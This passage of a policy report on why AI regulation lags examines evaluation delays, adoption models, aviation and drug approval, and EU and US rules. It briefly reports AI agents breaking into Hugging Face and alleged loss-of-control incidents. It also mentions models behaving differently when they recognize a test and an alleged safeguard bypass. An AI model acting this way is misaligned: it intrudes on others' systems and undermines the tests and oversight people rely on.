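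More access would not remove every delay. Three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers say have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Publication takes time too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before the evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but it means people use the system for longer without knowing about the fault.

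### The evidence that reaches regulators

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and anyone may submit evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied who submits it. They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, left out very short submissions and mass campaigns, and analysed the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. The middle column of the table comes from their statistical model.

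| Type of commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | No significant difference |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited mostly websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often. Tran and colleagues investigated the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information and found little sign of it in the comments. They suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a way of delaying rules, since the companies supply so little evidence themselves.

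The citation counts can't establish that motive. Not all the businesses in the study develop AI, and a company can describe its own test results without citing anything. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying or testifying to Congress. The pattern is still awkward for regulators, because the universities and civil society groups that cite the most research rarely have access to unreleased models.

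Much of the research that commenters cite is also very new. About 42 per cent of citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when the comment arrived. Of these preprints, 43.5 per cent have since appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Regulators who accepted only reviewed work would have had to ignore much of the research commenters cited. Businesses relied on preprints most when they cited their own research, in 75 of 117 cases.

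### Evidence from use after release

Monitoring a model in use can answer some questions better than formal tests can. After testing o3 and o4-mini, METR wrote that testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Monitoring avoids two of the difficulties described above. Users try out far more tasks than any tester could list, and monitoring shows how the model behaves in real use, even if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The crash reports that exposed the pattern of Autopilot failures, for example, came from ordinary driving.

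But monitoring produces evidence only after people have started to rely on the system, and it misses errors that nobody notices, such as those made by the always-wrong adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments. It works best for failures that leave a trace, such as a crash or a break-in, and worst for bad advice that sounds plausible.

The developer also holds most of the records. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, the company's records contained many incidents besides the best-known failure of 2026. Dave and colleagues point out that clinical trials and aviation deal with this problem through compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. Most AI companies' risk management is still voluntary, so the public learns about failures largely when a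 company, a victim or a court reveals them.

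## Theories of why rules arrive late

Lawmakers who learn of a system's failures from a company, a victim or a court are usually too late to prevent them. Scholars were asking why rules arrive late long before chatbots existed. They disagree about how much early reliance is to blame, and therefore about how to get rules in place sooner.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which refiners and engine makers had relied on in their designs for decades.

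A system is entrenched when it is hard to withdraw because work, skills and contracts depend on it. For example, a clerk who can no longer classify claims by hand would struggle to work without the system. Because nobody can predict a technology's effects well, Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct later, rather than giving up on control.

### The pacing problem

Rules may also be late because lawmaking is slow, whether or not anyone depends on the technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls the widening gap between fast technical change and slow legal institutions the pacing problem. Marchant, a law professor, argues in the book that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades.

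Slow lawmaking also produces outdated law, because a rule written for one version of a technology may not fit the next. In Marchant's example, the US Congress tied air pollution requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Enforcing the old requirements after a revision would have been absurd, and Congress could have foreseen this.

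### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess, partly because of the testing problems described in the previous section. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

This argument resembles Collingridge's dilemma but adds that rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. Once companies have paid to comply with a bad rule and inspectors have built careers on enforcing it, some of them will defend it.

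| Explanation | Why rules are late | Would faster lawmaking solve it? | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collingridge's dilemma | People already depend on the technology when the harm becomes clear | Only if lawmakers also knew of the harm early | Keep the technology easy to withdraw |
| Pacing problem | Legislatures, agencies and courts take years to act | Yes | Faster procedures and rules that are easy to update |
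| Evidence dilemma | Good evidence appears slowly | No, it might produce more rules based on weak evidence | Earlier and better tests |

The explanations also lead to different predictions about how early reliance affects the delay. If slow institutions were the whole cause, a legislature would take about as long to regulate a product with a thousand users as one with a hundred million. If entrenchment matters too, the delay between the first good evidence and the first rule should grow with the number of people who depend on the product. This is hard to test because popular products attract more attention from politicians, which may speed up the rules.

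### Dividing the lag into parts

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes measuring each stage of the delay separately. The paper is mainly about how robots and other AI-controlled machines affect workers. Its term "governance lag" is broader than "regulatory lag" because it includes how long people wait for help.

- **Observational lag** is the time until officials can reliably see where a system is in use and what it changes.
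- **Institutional lag** runs from a verified sign of trouble to a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty or a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count.
- **Distributive lag** runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the people affected.

The lags often occur in this order but can overlap. Liu would also measure coverage, because a regulator may respond quickly to every system it knows about and still miss most systems.

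In the case of Epic's sepsis alert, missing evidence and slow institutions each account for a large part of the delay in regulation. At least three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan test, and another three and a half before the US required disclosure of how such models were developed.

Liu, however, counts the start of a formal review as a response, which makes agencies look faster than they are. On that definition, the institutional lag for Tesla's Autopilot ended when NHTSA opened its investigation after the fatal crash of May 2016, although companies had no duty to report such crashes until June 2021.

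Liu proposes four measures to shorten the lags.

| Measure | Lag it addresses | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deployment reports | Observational | Large users, installers and platform operators regularly report where systems run, which tasks they take over and how working hours change |
| Duties along the supply chain | Institutional | Model makers, robot makers, installers and users each answer for the decisions they control |
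| Triggers | Observational and institutional | Crossing a preset threshold starts a review, retraining or notice to workers |
| Automatic adjustment funds | Distributive | Contributions from employers or charges on deployment pay for wage insurance and retraining |

In Liu's example of a trigger, a review of a warehouse company would start if its robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. Liu says that nobody has validated these figures and that companies might manipulate the numbers they report, so the plan includes audits. A regulator could apply the same idea to software by requiring an independent test once, say, 50 hospitals had installed a program, so that wider use would bring the test forward. But Liu concedes that data on the newest robots are limited, and so argues for measuring the lag without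 showing how long it is.

### Adopt now or wait a year

A late rule is a mistake only if an earlier one would have done more good. In an invented example, a system yields benefits of 10 a year for 10 years, and a benefit next year is worth the same as one today. The system has a 20 per cent chance of also causing harm of 60 a year, which becomes apparent after one year of use. If the system is harmless, it is worth 100 over the ten years. If it is harmful, each year of use does a net harm of 50.

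| Choice | Use can stop at once | Stopping takes three more years |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 70 | 40 |
| Wait a year, if a trial would reveal the harm | 72 | 72 |
| Wait a year, if only use reveals the harm | 62 | 32 |

In a simple example, a system has an 80% chance of being harmless and giving 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of doing 50 units of harm a year. If the harm shows after one year and use can stop immediately, adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. If stopping takes three more years, a harmful system does 200 units of harm, so the value falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Waiting a year for a trial that reveals the harm is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, because a harmless system has nine years left and nobody uses a harmful one. If only use reveals the harm, waiting loses a year of benefits without showing whether the system is harmful.

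In this illustration, being able to stop quickly is worth 30. The trial is worth 32 when stopping takes three years, but only 2 to people who can stop quickly. It is free here, but if it cost more than 2, people who can stop quickly would do better to adopt at once.

If use can stop at once, waiting is better only when the trial catches the harm more than 80 per cent of the time. If stopping takes three more years, a trial that catches it more than 20 per cent of the time is enough. With a perfect trial, waiting is better if the chance of harm exceeds about 17 per cent when use can stop at once, or about 5 per cent when it can't.

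The case for waiting depends on how entrenched an AI system would become in the meantime and on whether a trial can reveal the harm. People who disagree about a ban or a compulsory trial may agree about the harm but disagree about one of these two questions.

### Economic models of adoption

Economists have built fuller models of this choice, and they reach opposite advice largely because they assume different ways of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt when

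gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster will happen, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, which shrinks the right-hand side for a given loss, so more sectors should adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent and set λ at 5 per cent. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

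With these values and an even chance of being unable to switch back, they calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits will last so long.

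These figures are not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one and that damage can reach five times a sector's output. At the lower growth rate, the formula implies that no sector should adopt the technology for about the first 18 years. A technology that was much better from the start would justify earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call the model a first attempt and stress how uncertain its parameters are.

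A more robust result is that companies adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A tax on each use equal to the expected damage that the company ignores would correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date while letting the others choose freely. They call this a regulatory sandbox, a term that more often means a supervised trial.

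Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm may come to light only through use. If people can stop using the technology, the chance to learn is then a reason to adopt faster. In the illustration, someone who could never learn whether the system was harmful would expect to lose 20 by using it for ten years, and would refuse it. Because a year's use reveals the harm, adoption is worth 70 if use can stop at once and still 40 if it can't stop at once.

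Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder. In his model, laboratory learning, which does not require the technology to be in use, never speeds up adoption, and it slows adoption when an optimistic planner cannot reverse it. He considers laboratory tests suitable for products such as medicines, but less suitable where people change their behaviour in response to AI. The British medical trial supports him, because tests of chatbots alone did not predict how well patients would do when using them.

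Gans also assumes that if everyone uses a harmful technology for one period, the harm is certain to become apparent. The chatbot experiments give reason to doubt this, because people who received no feedback followed an adviser that was always wrong. In the illustration, if the harm took five years to become apparent, adopting now would be worth 30 even if use could then stop at once. If stopping took three more years, adopting now would be worth nothing. Learning by use therefore supports early adoption only where somebody is measuring the results.

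Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about the harm. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit halfway, whereas a government might fail to carry out a threat to ban a product that voters had come to like.

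A pilot in a tenth of workplaces shows the appeal of a speed limit on adoption. If the pilot revealed the harm as reliably as full use, it would be worth 71.8 in the illustration, or 68.8 if stopping took three more years. But if a small pilot had only one chance in ten of revealing the harm, it would be worth 62.8 even if use stopped immediately, which is less than adopting everywhere at once. A speed limit also requires a regulator who can measure how widely a technology is used and enforce the cap, so it cannot work while the observational lag is long.

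### Proof before use

Aviation and medicine regulators avoid much of the lag by requiring companies to show that their products are safe before they are used. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which conventionally means about one in a billion flight hours. Certifying a new type of aircraft commonly takes five to nine years.

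The economist Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues estimated in 2016 that each approved drug costs about 2.6 billion dollars to develop, including the cost of failed drugs and of having money tied up. A later study by Olivier Wouters and colleagues put the median nearer 1 billion. The delay also harms patients, some of whom die or stay ill while an effective drug is in trials.

Part of this cost pays for useful information, since DiMasi's team found that only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Thalidomide shows what the rule can prevent. Doctors in West Germany and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug without better evidence, and the United States had few cases.

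Approval can also fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, so it mainly reviewed what had changed. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

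A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, a delay he judged catastrophic. Two problems in this case are also familiar from AI. The seller controlled much of the evidence, and the approval rested on a guess about how people would behave when the automation went wrong.

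The FAA was also slow to act on what it learned from the 737 MAX in service. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Aviation is still a strong case for requiring proof before use. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX within days of deciding to, and investigators had flight recorders that showed what the software had done, but few organisations that use AI can withdraw it that quickly or have comparable records.

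### The case for late or soft rules

Some lawyers think the lag is mostly an illusion, because general law already covers new technology. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that courts can apply contract, negligence and fraud law to AI, as they have to earlier inventions. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate against it. His examples include the printing press, comic books, radio and video games.

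General law applies from the day of release, but it depends on lawsuits, and victims can sue only after they notice the harm and trace it to a cause. A patient whose hospital missed an infection may never learn that a program gave them a low risk score. Dickinson's historical examples are mostly media, where many of the fears were about morals. Medicines would be a less reassuring comparison, because general law already applied when thalidomide went on sale and did not stop people from taking it.

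Dickinson objects to early rules because lawmakers have to guess where a technology is heading, large companies influence the result, and small competitors may be unable to afford compliance. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Procedures for changing rules have also become so burdensome that agencies often leave outdated ones in place. Marchant and Dickinson agree that lawmaking is slow. Dickinson takes this as a reason to hold back, because mistakes will last, while Marchant wants rules that are easier to correct.

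Marchant's suggestions include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, and mandatory periodic reviews. These limit the damage from a badly aimed rule, but Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that legislatures often renew expiring rules without reconsidering them. Broad principles last longer than detailed requirements but leave companies less sure of what the law demands. A badly aimed early rule is likely to do less harm if it requires only disclosure or crash reports, because it produces evidence without specifying how the product must work.

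Soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court directly enforces, is a faster way to set rules. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that soft law is easier to change and to try out, and that it applies across national borders. He recalls claims some 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and notes that the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can still be enforced indirectly. Leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists have followed agreed standards, and courts may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that its industry has accepted.

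Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. Marchant adds that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. Soft law is therefore weakest where a rule would stop companies selling something, though it is quickest where they already want a common standard.

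### Authorising each use

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose proof before use in a form meant to suit AI. They argue that a model can be allowed to make important decisions without the understanding of its inner workings that many people want, just as hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of their brains, relying on exams, supervision, records of results and the power to withdraw a licence. They would authorise each sensitive use separately because AI's abilities are uneven, as the previous section described. They cite an experiment in which consultants using AI did better than those without it on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem beyond the system's abilities.

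Under their proposal, a use needs six things before an authority can consider approving it:

- a defined scope;
- outputs or decisions that others can check;
- monitoring after release;
- a named organisation that answers for it;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
- a procedure, with triggers set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing it.

A use that lacks any of the six points fails, however well it does on the others. Konrad and colleagues rated existing American regulation on the same points, mostly from their reading of the rules, and gave every field at least one low rating.

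| Field | Points rated low |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Monitoring |
| Credit | Monitoring |
| Employment | Withdrawal |
| Autonomous vehicles and critical infrastructure | Appeal |
| Criminal justice | Checking, monitoring, appeal and withdrawal |

Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices authorised by the FDA, in which the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for monitoring after sale. Applied strictly, their proposal would block most of the devices now in hospitals. They would accept that result, but a hospital might then go back to a method with more errors, and the proposal has no step for comparing the device with the method it replaced.

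Under the proposal, whoever puts a general-purpose model into a hospital or a bank would need approval for that use only, which answers the objection that nobody can approve such a model for everything. The proposal works less well when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain, because no hospital has chosen the tool and the developer can disclaim diagnosis, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Health.

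A rule's most useful requirement may be a plan for withdrawing the AI system. In the illustration, being able to stop at once raises the value of early adoption from 40 to 70, and lawmakers can require such a plan without knowing what the harm will be. They could oblige a hospital to keep its old procedure working, or a company to write contracts that let customers leave quickly. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. The rule would have to come early, though, because an organisation that has already lost its fallback would need to rebuild it first.

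## How far European and American rules have lagged

The European Union began writing a general law on AI 19 months before ChatGPT was released, yet parts of that law will not apply until 2027 and 2028. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026, although several states had passed their own laws. The dates on legal documents make it easy to calculate how long each rule took, but it is much harder to say whether the rules came late because people already depended on AI.

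### The dates of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classed systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, as high-risk. Their makers would have to meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight before selling them. Most other systems would face few or no new duties.

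This approach works for software with one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single use to classify, and the proposal had no separate rules for such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still preparing their versions of the law. In December 2023 the two institutions agreed on a common text that included rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that every maker must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

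The table gives the main dates, with intervals in whole months.

| Event | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 19 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 | 26 |
| Rules on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
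| Commission can fine makers of those models, and chatbots must identify themselves as AI | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 | 60 |
| High-risk rules apply to AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 | 68 |

ChatGPT had 100 million users by the end of January 2023, and the EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply 30 months later, which is the regulatory lag as defined here. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under those rules for another year, so the lag before they were enforceable was 42 months. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, so for them the lag is 54 months.

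No such calculation is possible for high-risk systems, because programs that rank job applicants or score borrowers spread gradually, and some were in use long before 2021. The proposal at least shows when officials thought rules were needed. Makers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have had 79 months from then before they must comply.

### Why the high-risk rules moved

In November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the Commission proposed to postpone them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest and fast-tracked them to meet the original date of 2 August 2026. They entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date. The amendments took a little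 over eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39 for the Act itself, though they mostly changed dates.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. According to the preamble, starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much to be justified.

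The standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't set an accuracy figure for a program that ranks job applicants. A harmonised standard fills in such details, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. The presumption applies only after the Commission has checked a standard against the Act and published a reference to it.

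CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and were then aiming for the end of 2026, according to *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the blog adamleonsmith, the delay was due to the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse committees in the history of European standards. The committee also had to write some requirements without an existing standard as a model.

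In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that if the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this step exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared it would undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The first result was a standard on quality management, the way a company organises its own checks. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the day it became applicable, ten weeks after the high-risk rules would have begun.

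National governments in the EU were late too. Each had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks products already on sale, and a notifying authority approves the organisations that test certain products beforehand. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found most countries behind schedule a week before the deadline. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) found that nine of the 27 countries had named both authorities. Another 12 had named one authority, drafted laws or made announcements, and six had done none of these. Of the five most populous countries, only Italy had named both.

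These failures make the official explanation credible. A company can't be sure that it complies with a standard that doesn't exist, and in most of the EU the rules would have had no designated enforcer. But the Commission contributed to the problem. It missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. The Act also allowed it to write its own specifications if the standards failed to appear, and it had not done so in time. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group for technology companies, argued that lawmakers should give businesses the same extra time they had given themselves.

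The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once the necessary standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Companies now know when to be ready, but faster work by the standards bodies will no longer bring the rules forward.

The postponement has also disappointed people who thought the rules too strict. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, legislators will face the same complaints in 2027. The Omnibus also delayed a possible source of evidence, the regulatory sandboxes in which AI systems undergo supervised trials. National governments now have until August 2027 to set them up, according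 to CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### The first months of enforcement

The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but a year without enforcement had consequences. Within a month of gaining its enforcement powers in August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks. The duty to publish had applied for a year, though some of these companies may have had older models with a later deadline. A second set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

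OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shortly before the AI Act's new enforcement powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an association of small technology firms that called this "an uncomfortable coincidence". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

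Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. Their most important complaint is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results and the computing power used in training. Until it can, the rules on general-purpose models will produce more disclosure but little independent evaluation.

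### Federal measures in the United States

The American federal government imposed a binding duty on AI developers before the EU did, then abolished it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used a wartime production law to make companies training the largest models report to the government, including on their safety tests. The Commerce Department was requiring these reports by the end of January 2024, a year after ChatGPT reached 100 million users and 18 months before the EU's rules on such models applied. The department proposed a permanent version that September but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

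The first binding American rule came before the first European one, but comparing the dates is misleading because the American rule lasted about a year and covered only a handful of companies. It was imposed by executive order, which a president can issue or cancel quickly because it needs no vote in Congress.

| Date | Federal measure | Binding on AI companies? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Yes, for makers of the largest models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
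| May 2025 | Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Yes, for online platforms | Platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours since May 2026 |
| July 2025 | Ten-year halt to state AI laws | No, it would have restricted states | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | No, it directs federal agencies | The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state laws |
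| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | No | It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| June 2026 | Export-control order on two Anthropic models | Yes, for Anthropic | The Commerce Department lifted it after 18 days |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest models | Only if it becomes law | Its sponsors were revising it in November |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | No | Six chief executives signed |

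Much of the federal effort since 2025 has concerned preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. This could have lengthened the lag in states that were ready to act. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a version that would set a minimum and let stricter state laws remain in force. Several of these details come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

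The export-control order was the fastest federal intervention. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff, and that the company responded by suspending both models worldwide. The dispute concerned an alleged method for getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it examined had revealed only minor weaknesses, of a kind also present in other companies' systems.

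The department allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the whole order on 30 June. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. The article describes the order as the first major use of export-control law against AI models themselves. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

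Officials can therefore stop a new model within days under a law written for other purposes. But companies have no published standard to meet, and outsiders can't judge whether the decision was sound. Sam Altman said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

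The September accord, by contrast, is public but optional. Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia signed it with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and that Trump encourages "self-policing" by the industry.

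Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. It also notes support in both parties for compulsory risk rules on the most advanced models. Trump can veto any bill, though, so a federal law in 2027 is possible but far from certain.

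### State laws

American states have filled part of the gap. The industry group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. The table lists some of the most relevant laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| Place | Law | Main requirement | Adopted | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI Video Interview Act | Employers must tell applicants that AI will analyse their interviews, and get their consent | August 2019 | January 2020 |
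| New York City | Local Law 144 | Hiring tools need a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | December 2021 | Enforced from July 2023 |
| Illinois | Amendment to the Human Rights Act | Employers must disclose AI used in hiring and may not let it discriminate | August 2024 | January 2026 |
| Illinois | Law on AI in therapy | AI may not provide therapy in place of a licensed professional | August 2025 | August 2025 |
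| California | SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| California | SB 243 | Companion chatbots must have safeguards, including for users with suicidal thoughts | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Large developers must have safety plans and report serious incidents | December 2025 | January 2027 |

California's duties on large developers took effect 35 months after ChatGPT reached 100 million users, five months later than the EU's rules on general-purpose models. However, California could enforce its law immediately, seven months before the EU could impose fines under its rules. A stricter Californian bill might have applied sooner, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from the industry. He objected that it targeted the largest models regardless of how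 risky their uses were. He signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later.

The laws on hiring are older because lawmakers could extend existing rules against discrimination to a new tool. New York City's law is one of the few that require independent evaluation, but its results have been poor. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

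State laws also vary, which raises costs for companies that operate nationwide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, argued that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and he opposed a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The evidence so far supports Fiefia on speed. Schruers's point about small firms is plausible, and Bluesky's withdrawal from Mississippi is an example, but he did not measure how often small firms withdraw.

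### Enforcement under older laws

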